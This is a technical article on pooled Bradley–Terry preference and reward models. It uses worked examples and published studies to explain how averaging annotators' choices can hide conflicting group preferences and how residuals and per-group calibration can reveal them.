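# Detecting Conflicting Preferences in Pooled Preference-Learning Models

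## Pooled preference models and a worked example

A preference-learning model predicts which option people will prefer. Researchers fit it to people's past choices, usually between two options. The standard version is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Psychologists and survey researchers have used it for decades to study health care, political choice and taste, and AI companies now use it to train chatbots.

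The choices nearly always come from many people. A pooled model is one model fitted to all of them together, with no record of who chose what. Its predictions may be poor because the people belong to groups that want opposite things, or because they want much the same thing but answer inconsistently. Collecting more answers will average out the inconsistency but won't resolve a conflict between groups. A pooled model can give exactly the same output in both situations, so a developer can't tell from the output alone which problem they have.

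### From choices to scores

In the simplest design, the researcher shows a person two options and requires them to choose one. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2009) describes a study of this kind at the University of Tübingen, in which 192 people looked at photographs of six contestants from a German television modelling show and judged which of two was more attractive. Each person judged all 15 possible pairs, for a total of 2,880 choices.

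For language models, the two options are responses to the same prompt, and the judges are annotators, often paid. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers commonly reduce this to a choice between A and B before training, so the strength of the preference is lost. Disagreement among annotators may be lost too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. With such data, developers usually train on the majority vote, which makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous verdict.

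The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score, s, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so researchers fix one score at zero and measure the others from there.

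To find the scores, one asks which values would have made the observed choices most probable. For n choices the log-likelihood is

ℓ(s) = Σ ln σ(s(chosen option) − s(rejected option)), summed over all n choices.

Each choice adds to a total the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. A confident wrong prediction lowers this total more than a hesitant wrong one, and fitting the model means finding the scores that make the total highest. The total includes everyone's choices but uses only one set of scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that this assumes all annotators share the same preference mechanism.

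Giving each option its own score works for six contestants but not for chatbot responses, since almost every response is new. One remedy is to describe each response by a list of numerical features and use a weighted sum of them as its score. Liu and colleagues note that fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses being compared.

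A reward model goes a step further and lets a neural network find the features. Developers take a language model that already exists and attach a small linear layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. For each comparison they compute the score of the chosen response and the score of the rejected one, and then adjust the network's weights to reduce

loss = −ln σ(s(chosen response) − s(rejected response)).

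This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so the statistical model is the same, although the system used to fit it is much larger. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass over the data, because repeated passes lead to overfitting. The trained reward model can score responses that no human has compared, and developers use those scores to train the language model.

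A pooled preference model's input is the prompt and the response, with no information about the annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input. The annotator's identity is the clearest example.

### Why developers pool the choices

Splitting the data is an old idea. Strobl and colleagues write that psychologists commonly fit separate Bradley–Terry models to different groups, such as younger and older participants. Pooling persists mostly for practical reasons.

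One problem is sample size, because every group-specific model, whether it is a separate model for each group or one that takes group membership as an input, has more to estimate from the same choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses an error bound for a model trained on one group alone, and the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In the paper's simulation with film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. With a separate reward model for each group, the minority's results came near the majority's only when its share reached roughly 20%. The groups were artificial and the paper argues for a rival method, so the 20% is not a general threshold. Still, the underlying problem is real, and it affects the small groups that one would most want to model separately.

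The records needed for a split often don't exist. About 115 annotators contributed to Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset, but, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes, the release does not link individual choices to them. HelpSteer2 also lacks annotator identities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, but acknowledges that this does not recover who the annotators were. Even with good records, someone has to decide which groups to use. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) observes that group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary, and that people's preferences may be too fluid for stable groups.

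A developer who intends to release one chatbot with one default behaviour also needs a single ranking of responses to train it on. Separate models for each group would only postpone the problem of combining the groups' preferences.

### Three cases with the same total

In this example, a chatbot can give a short answer, A, or a long answer, B, to the same question. Real annotators disagree about which kind is better. One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements by hand and identified length as one of the causes in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2.

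The numbers from here on are invented. A developer has 1,000 comparisons of A with B, 700 from group 1 and 300 from group 2. Across both groups, 620 of the choices went to A. Three different populations could have produced that total.

| Case | Group 1 choosing A (of 700) | Group 2 choosing A (of 300) | Total choosing A | Pooled score difference | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict | 560 (80%) | 60 (20%) | 620 (62%) | 0.49 | 62% |
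| 2. Shared noise | 434 (62%) | 186 (62%) | 620 (62%) | 0.49 | 62% |
| 3. Unequal intensity | 455 (65%) | 165 (55%) | 620 (62%) | 0.49 | 62% |

In the conflict case, the groups lean in opposite directions. In the shared-noise case, both groups lean equally towards A, and we assume that the 38% who chose B were wavering and might choose differently on another day. The counts would be the same if a steady 38% of each group preferred long answers. In the unequal-intensity case, both groups lean towards A, but group 1 does so more strongly or more consistently than group 2.

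Now fit the pooled model. Only the difference d = s(A) − s(B) matters, so the log-likelihood is

ℓ(d) = 620 ln σ(d) + 380 ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of the log-likelihood is 620 − 1,000σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.62, so d = ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The pooled model uses only the counts 620 and 380 and ignores which group each choice came from. Both counts are the same in all three cases, so the fitted d is too.

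So anything computed from the pooled fit and the pooled choices will also match across the three cases. The maximum log-likelihood is about −664 in each. The model always predicts A and is right 620 times out of 1,000. Testing on held-out data, choices kept back from the fitting, doesn't help, because on average a fresh sample from the same mixture of people also splits 62 to 38. A hundred thousand comparisons with the same shares would make the 0.49 estimate more precise, but the three cases would be just as hard to tell apart.

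Overall accuracy therefore cannot reveal conflict. With shared noise, an accuracy of 62% reflects a difficult question, and no model could do better without knowing more about the individuals. In the conflict case, accuracy is also 62%, but the two groups have fairly clear views. Their separate score differences would be about +1.39 and −1.39, and the pooled difference of 0.49 describes neither group.

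Pooling is the right choice with shared noise. The standard error on the share choosing A is about 1.5 percentage points from all 1,000 choices, compared with 2.8 points from group 2's 300 alone, and the extra precision has no downside because the groups really are alike.

### What counts as failing

Whether a pooled model has failed depends on what it was for. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty. The developer might want an average preference, a subgroup's preference, an individual's preference, or some aggregate that holds up across groups. People who say that a pooled model "fails" tend to conflate three complaints.

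The mildest is that it predicts worse than a model that includes group membership. In the conflict case, it forecasts 62% for everyone when the truth is 80% for some and 20% for others. It also predicts slightly worse under unequal intensity, where neither group leans towards B. Poorer prediction is therefore evidence that the groups differ, but not that they disagree about which answer is better.

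A more serious fault, found only in the conflict case of the three, is that the model ranks the options the wrong way round for one group. The pooled model places A above B, but group 2 chose B in 240 of its 300 comparisons. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a way of training reward models for minorities, starts from the premise that a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority group's preferences. In the example, this happens because the larger group contributes more comparisons to the pooled share. If the groups had been the same size, with the same 80% and 20%, the pooled share would have been 50% and the score difference zero, just as if nobody could tell the two answers apart.

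A ranking that is wrong for a minority can still be defensible. If one chatbot must serve everybody and the only issue is the length of an answer, following the 62% seems reasonable. The third complaint is that nobody would defend the collective ranking itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled model gives that information a low score. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students lose advice that would have shown them how to afford college.

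The paper also proves that, given unlimited data and every pair of options being equally likely to come up, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. With two options, this is majority rule. The ranking doesn't account for how much a choice matters to the person making it, and a further theorem shows that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous choices alone.

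If different groups judge different pairs, the result can be worse than majority rule. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and both groups prefer X to Y. Group 1 likes Z best and group 2 likes it least. Group 1 happens to compare only X with Z, and 80% choose Z. Group 2 happens to compare only Y with Z, and 80% choose Y. The pooled model scores Z 1.39 above X and Y 1.39 above Z. It therefore scores Y 2.77 above X and predicts that 94% of people will choose Y over X, even though both groups prefer X. The model fits its training comparisons perfectly, so knowing the groups would not improve its predictions on them.

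## Conflict, unequal intensity, noise and absent opinions

Two groups can have opposite preferences on one comparison and agree on another. In the example with three answers, both groups preferred X to Y and disagreed only about Z. A definition of conflict therefore has to apply to a single comparison.

Take a pair of options, A and B, and let p(g) be the probability that a random member of group g, on seeing the pair once, chooses A. Groups g and h conflict over the pair if

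p(g) > ½ and p(h) < ½, or the other way round,

and if this would still hold when both groups answered again. The probabilities describe the groups, not just the people who happened to take part. If six out of ten people choose A in one group and four out of ten in the other, that could easily be luck. The second condition is about where each majority lies, so individual members may change their answers as long as the majority stays put.

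Medical statisticians use the same idea. They call it a qualitative interaction when one treatment works better for some patients and the alternative works better for the rest, as *Quint*, a paper on software for finding such patients, explains. A quantitative interaction is a difference in the size of the effect. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* reports tests for both in the LEADER drug trial, comparing American patients with the others. The test for unequal size gave p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold, and the test for a reversal gave p = 0.40. The second result doesn't prove that the drug worked in the same direction everywhere, because tests for reversal have little power.

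### What can pass for conflict

Unequal intensity is the simplest case. In the worked example, the shares of 65% and 55% give Bradley–Terry score differences of about 0.62 and 0.20. The shares don't show whether group 2 cares less or answers less consistently, but either way, a model that puts A first ranks the options correctly for both groups.

Noise is the part of an answer that wouldn't recur if the same person faced the same question again. There is a lot of it: Jenke and King (2026), in *Who’s to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that on average 23% of respondents changed their answer to an identical two-way question, where coin-tossing would give 50%. Suppose that a fraction ε of a group's answers are coin tosses. If the group's share for A would otherwise be p, then

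observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε/2.

If half of the answers are coin tosses, a true share of 20% appears as 35%. The tosses move the share towards 50% but not past it. This noise can make a conflict look milder than it is, but it can make one appear where none exists only by chance, when the sample is too small.

That reasoning depends on errors falling equally on both sides. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators who were less consistent across similar prompts gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, if one group contained more careless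 annotators and carelessness lowered ratings, the two groups could fall on opposite sides of a threshold even if their preferences were the same.

Some answers reflect no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, where one annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same policy questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Converse took this to mean that many of them had no opinion. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions. Jenke and King reject both explanations as the main cause and attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in how people decide. When they improved the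 wording of four questions from a national election survey, people switched answers about as often as before. If Jenke and King are right, a person who switches may well have a preference. Over many askings, that person's answers would favour one side, while those of someone with no opinion would split about evenly.

A forced choice hides how many people have no opinion. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate the limits on that share, assuming that people without a preference pick at random. In the worked example, where 62% choose A, their formula allows up to 76% of people to have no preference. If 24% always choose A and the other 76% toss a coin, half of the coin-tossers (38%) also choose A, which brings the total to 62%.

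A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One PRISM annotator scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Constructed preferences can look stable while the setting stays the same. If one group reads answers on phones and another on large screens, their opposite verdicts on a long answer might recur every week but disappear once the groups swap devices. Both groups need to see the same material in the same format before anyone calls their disagreement a conflict.

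In practice it is hard to tell a constructed preference from an absent one. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, attributing 25 to absent opinions and 14 to constructed preferences. They counted erratic scores for a greeting as an absent opinion, for example, because a greeting offers nothing to have a preference about. Because they relied largely on content in this way, the counts tell us more about the exchanges than about what the annotators were thinking.

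Annotators may also read the instruction differently. One may take the more "helpful" answer to be the more informative one, while another takes it to be the more supportive one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this, because each annotator will answer the same way every time. If the two readings are common in different groups, the groups' choices meet the definition of conflict, even though the groups might agree completely on which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. To find out, researchers have to rewrite the instruction and ask again. Until they do, they can safely claim only that the groups' choices conflict, not that their preferences do.

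### Hard cases for the definition

Two groups at 52% and 48% conflict under the definition, but the conflict hardly matters. If the groups are the same size, giving each its favourite answer would satisfy 52% of people instead of 50%. In the conflict case of the worked example, the same step raises the figure from 62% to 80%. Each group would also need to supply about 2,400 independent choices to reduce the 95% margin of error to two percentage points. A developer should decide how far from one half a share must be to count before looking at the data, based on what is at stake.

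In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use a similar-looking split, 51% to 49%, to argue for reward models that adapt to the user. Their split is within a single audience whose members each have a definite preference, so always giving the more popular answer leaves the same 49% unhappy every time. An almost even split can therefore occur with almost no conflict between groups or with firm disagreement between individuals.

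The difference matters when a group is itself split. If half of group 2 always chooses A and half always chooses B, the group's share is exactly one half, so by the definition it conflicts with nobody, even though half of its members oppose the majority of group 1. Saravanan and colleagues define a measure, τ, that captures disagreement between individuals. Each choice of A scores +1 and each choice of B scores −1, and τ is the variance across people of their average scores over many repetitions of the question. It is 0 if everybody chooses A equally often, and 1 if half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B. Here is τ for the three cases of the worked example, under two assumptions about the people in them.

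| Case (share choosing A in groups 1 and 2) | τ if each member wavers at the group's rate | τ if each person always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict (80%, 20%) | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 2. Equal shares (62%, 62%) | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3. Unequal intensity (65%, 55%) | 0.01 | 0.94 |

If people are firm, τ is the same in every row because 62% of them choose A in each. A high τ shows that individuals disagree and will continue to disagree, but finding out whether the groups disagree also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Even in the conflict case, 140 of the 380 choices for B came from group 1, and a different grouping might better separate the people who choose A from those who choose B.

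Groups can also look opposed because they ask for different things. Suppose that both groups prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for an explanation, 80% of the time in each case. If 90% of group 1's prompts are factual but only 10% of group 2's are, group 1 will choose the short answer 74% of the time and group 2 only 26%, although they don't disagree on any prompt. Barreto and colleagues allow for this by giving each person their own distribution of prompts and defining the probability of a choice for each person and prompt. A pooled model that takes the prompt into account can serve both groups. Some datasets don't allow a direct check. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two annotators in PRISM rate the same item.

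The last case compares one person who likes both very short and very long answers with two people who each like one kind. When choosing between a very short answer and a very long one, the first person picks each about half the time, and the other two, taken together, also split evenly. A model whose score can only rise or fall steadily with length would give length no weight in either situation. Comparisons with a medium-length answer distinguish the two situations. The person who likes both extremes will prefer either of them to the medium answer, but the other two will still split evenly if each likes an answer better the closer it is to their favourite length. A more flexible score can therefore fit the single person's preferences but not the pair's, because no single ranking suits both people.

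### The disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues tried to sort real disagreements by cause. MultiPref's annotators could call a response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless all the answers were ties or slight preferences. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs diverged. HelpSteer2's annotators instead scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point gap between the scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. On that basis, 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs diverged. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, so most of MultiPref's diverging pairs had a significant preference on only one side.

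Annotators who share the same preferences could produce rates like these through error alone. Suppose four annotators share a preference on every pair, but each independently gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. All four would give the same answer on about 60% of pairs (0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴) and disagree on the other 40%. This calculation ignores ties and the rule about strength. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as errors, but even strong preferences can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who had called one answer much better favoured it again in only 73.9% of repeats.

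The 39% figure also doesn't show which annotators disagreed. According to *Whose Gold?*, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each MultiPref pair. A pair counts as diverging whether one crowdworker differed from the other three annotators or both crowdworkers opposed both experts.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

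| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

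Three of the authors then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to test their agreement. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when they compared the full set of causes for each pair. Krippendorff's α, which gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The categories are usable, but the three quite often chose different causes for the same disagreement between annotators.

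Some of the ten causes of disagreement fit the look-alikes better than they fit conflict. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other imitates the server's command line. Annotators who disagreed may have read the request differently, and might agree if they knew what the user wanted. Similarly, an annotator who missed a factual error might change their verdict after learning of it. Disagreements over length, format and taste are more likely to reflect conflict.

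### Does a sensible cause rule out noise?

The evidence from Zhang and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that most of the disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. They assigned the causes by reading the pairs, and they didn't ask the same annotators to judge the same pairs again. The two answers about the necklace would differ in length even if everyone agreed about them. To show that length divides people, the researchers would also have to classify pairs with unanimous verdicts and find fewer differences in length there, but they classified only pairs on which annotators disagreed.

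A disagreement with a sensible cause may still be noise. If the long answer is more thorough and the short one is easier to read, the same person may waver between them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read and found that those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. The study interprets this as indecision.

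Asking annotators for their reasons wouldn't be enough. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. One person had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

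So people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, but this doesn't show that their original choice was arbitrary. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which made the swap hard to spot, and some participants who missed it gave reasons that fitted their original choice. *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, which reports a similar experiment with moral opinions, warns against concluding that people who miss a swap have no real attitudes.

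The closest thing to the missing check was done on a different task, natural language inference. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, but 37.6% of the 500 items had at least one label that its own annotator no longer supported. Most of the variation therefore held up on review, but many well-explained labels turned out to be mistakes, though some annotators may have changed their minds after reading one another's explanations. These proportions can't be assumed to hold for MultiPref, because an inference label can be wrong in a way that a preference about length cannot.

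## The errors a pooled model makes when groups conflict

With enough data, a pooled model's predictions settle on an average of the groups' choices, weighted by the number of comparisons each group supplied. In the conflict case of the worked example, the average is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive this result from the standard reward-model loss. They also prove a lower limit on the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that would suit a given group. The limit is proportional to 1 minus the group's share of the data, so, other things being equal, the pooled parameters are further from a small group's than from a large group's.

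A pooled model can fail a small group even when one output could satisfy everyone. In the paper's simulation with film reviews, most people wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted concise text and hardly cared about sentiment. Short, positive text would have suited both groups, but the language model trained on the pooled scores wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

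The pooled model averages people's choices rather than how much they gain or lose. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people mildly prefer an option to the alternative and 30% strongly oppose it. Suppose the score differences are +1 and −3. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so by that measure the alternative is better. But 73% of the first group and 5% of the second choose the option, or 53% overall, so the pooled model ranks it first. The total never falls below 51%, however strongly the 30% object.

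### How the pooled model ranks several options

On a single pair, a Bradley–Terry model can match any share exactly. With more options it usually can't match every pair at once, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not in general a Bradley–Terry model, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove. By the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues mentioned earlier, the ranking that results follows Borda count, an option's average chance of beating the others. The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Let p(a, c) be the share of the whole population that chooses a over c. For every option a, the fitted scores satisfy

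Σ σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all other options c.

The left side adds up the model's predicted chances of a beating each rival, and the right side adds up the observed shares. If a does better on average than b, the model can match both totals only if a scores higher than b.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models meet none of these assumptions exactly. In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z, nobody had compared X with Y, and the model ranked Y over X although both groups preferred X.

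Shirali and colleagues show that a pooled model's ranking of options can depend heavily on which other options they are compared with. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, although nobody's preferences have changed. This effect persists even with unlimited comparisons. In another example, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it ranks first because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others.

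Average utility is the average over people of how good each option is for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with it if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, provided that small differences between deviations are possible. Random quirks of taste might meet these conditions, but group preferences generally don't, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next, and because some subjects, such as the Pell Grant, divide people more than others.

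Violating the condition doesn't always produce a wrong ranking. In the conflict case, the two groups' score differences average +0.55, so averaging utilities would also rank A first. But the paper proves that the pooled model can misorder options even when the majority favours the option with higher average utility in every pair.

### The discount on firm preferences

Aouad and colleagues work out where the distortion comes from in a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. If the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights point in the same direction as an average of people's individual weights, with each person counted in proportion to

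the average of p(1 − p) over pairs,

where p is that person's chance of choosing the first response. This quantity is largest for people who waver. Someone who chooses one side 60% of the time on a pair contributes 0.24 to it, and someone who does so 95% of the time contributes about 0.05.

In the limit, the influence of the people with the firmest preferences levels off. Their weight shrinks towards zero, but it multiplies a preference that grows just as fast, much as a voter who cares enormously still has only one vote. The paper therefore overstates the result when it concludes that the model ignores these people. It is also debatable whether limiting their influence is a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and consistent choices may reflect careful answering rather than strong feeling.

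The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, picks the scores that agree with the most choices, rather than scores that match how often people chose each side. It recovers the ranking by average utility if deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person above the average there is another equally far below it. Two internally uniform groups of unequal size can never meet this condition. In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator would make the same mistake as the ordinary model, because it too favors the option chosen 53% of the time.

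In tests on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from summaries of real survey interviews, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the true average ranking from about 13% to under 8%. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human-feedback datasets. The method is easy to adopt because it doesn't require data on who made each choice, but this also means it can't show which groups disagree.

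### Signed residuals in the three cases

To see where a pooled model errs, a developer has to compare its predictions with each group's choices. The signed residual is the observed share choosing an option minus the predicted share. In all three cases of the worked example, the pooled model predicts that 62% will choose A.

| Case | Group 1 residual | Group 2 residual | Residuals times number of choices |
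|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict | +0.18 | −0.42 | +126 − 126 = 0 |
| 2. Shared noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Unequal intensity | +0.03 | −0.07 | +21 − 21 = 0 |

The last column is zero in every row because of how the model is fitted. The slope of the log-likelihood, 620 − 1,000σ(d), is the sum of all the residuals, and it is zero at the best fit. If one group's residual is positive, the other's must therefore be negative, and group 2's must be 700/300, or about 2.3, times as large as group 1's. Opposite signs and a larger error for the minority show that the groups differ, but this pattern occurs when their preferences differ only in intensity as well as when they conflict.

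A better sign of conflict is that a group chooses against the model's ranking more than half the time on held-out data. In the conflict case, the model ranks A first, but 80% of group 2 chooses B. When the model predicts a 62% chance of choosing A, a group's residual must be below −0.12 for most of the group to choose B. Group 2's residual is −0.42 under conflict, but only −0.07 under unequal intensity.

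The other group's choices still need checking, because the groups conflict on a pair only when their majorities choose different options. In the example with X, Y and Z, both groups would choose against the model on the pair X and Y, and the error would come from the model and the choice of comparisons.

When the model has several features, the residuals sum to zero for each feature once each residual is multiplied by the difference in that feature between the two responses. They need not sum to zero for anything the model leaves out. If both groups choose shorter answers more often than predicted, the model probably misjudges the effect of length for everyone. If one group chooses shorter answers more often than predicted and the other chooses longer ones more often than predicted, the groups differ in their preferences about length. Neural reward models satisfy these conditions only roughly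 because developers usually stop training early. Even an exact fit leaves some imbalance on held-out data. Formal tests of whether residuals vary with a recorded characteristic, such as age, start from similar sums.

### Lower accuracy for one group

Many studies report accuracy by group, but a gap between two groups that are both above 50% has too many possible causes to indicate conflict. Under unequal intensity, the pooled model correctly predicts 65% of group 1's choices and 55% of group 2's, although it ranks the options correctly for both. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) defines a fair reward model as one that is equally likely to rank a pair correctly for each group. A model can fail that standard because of conflict, noisier answers or a shortage of data.

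*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) created an accuracy gap while keeping the preferences fixed. The study took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and used rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American Language, keeping the original verdict on which response was better. All 17 reward models tested did worse on the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. The gap shows that the models handle the dialect less well, but it does not show whether its speakers want different answers. Some of the drop may also come from awkward translation, since speakers of the dialect gave one set of the translation rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier test.

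A group can also be hard to predict because its members supplied little data or disagree among themselves. *PAFO* found that, on one dataset, all three personalised reward models were substantially less accurate for people with minority preference styles. These models use information about the individual user, so averaging over groups can't be the whole explanation. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained separate classifiers on the fairness judgements of different demographic groups and tested each on the others' judgements. The classifiers did not clearly do best on the group they were trained on. The judgements of women, White people, people over 38 and political independents seemed easier to predict, whichever group's data the classifier was trained on.

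Accuracy below 50% is much harder to explain by noise, because random choices can pull the model's true accuracy on a group toward 50% but not below it. Reversed labels could still be the cause, or the group may have misread the instruction and picked the worse answer. Reading a few of the comparisons is an easy way to rule these out. Chance can also push accuracy below 50% in a small sample. With 300 independent choices and an accuracy of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points, but it grows if a few annotators supplied most of the choices.

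### Errors on particular topics

If groups disagree about length, a pooled model should make errors mainly on pairs that differ in length. Noise can also concentrate errors on certain pairs, because people choose least consistently when they like two options about equally.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found such a cluster in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Of the 950 posts in the test set with some disagreement, 42.6% divided annotators only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. A classifier trained on the majority vote correctly classified 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones.

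The paper attributes the cluster to different thresholds for hatred. As evidence against careless reading, it reports that 73.1% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words as the basis for their verdicts. That makes it unlikely that most of them missed the relevant passage. But two people could highlight the same slur and each be unsure which label it deserves, so the overlap doesn't show whether annotators had stable thresholds or were wavering. The paper acknowledges that three labels per post, with no information about the annotators, can't distinguish real differences in threshold from noise. The lower accuracy on disputed posts can't either, since a label decided by two votes to one is hard to predict in both cases.

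For choices between responses, the direction of the errors within a topic is useful evidence of conflict. If errors cluster on political prompts, a developer can compute how often each group prefers a given kind of response on those prompts and check whether the groups' majorities disagree.

### Miscalibration and misplaced confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it predicts 62% for A, people choose A about 62% of the time. The pooled model is calibrated overall in all three cases, but in two of them it is not calibrated within each group. The two groups choose A 65% and 55% of the time when their preferences differ in intensity, and 80% and 20% of the time when their preferences conflict.

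The pattern over many predictions is more informative than the size of the error. Suppose the model predicts 80% on some pairs and 20% on others. If half of a group's answers are coin tosses, its observed shares will be 65% and 35%, which are closer to 50% but in the same order as the predictions. If the group reverses the model's ranking, its observed shares will be 20% and 80%.

Averaging over topics can hide the difference. If a group agrees with the model on three-quarters of pairs and reverses it on the rest, then where the model predicts 80%, the group's average share is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, the same as with the coin tosses. Calibration by group therefore requires a separate check for the topics or attributes that might divide people.

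Confident errors can also be a sign of conflict between groups, but only when the dissenting group is small. If group 2 supplied 5% of the comparisons instead of 30%, the pooled model would predict a 77% chance of choosing A, while 80% of group 2 would still choose B.

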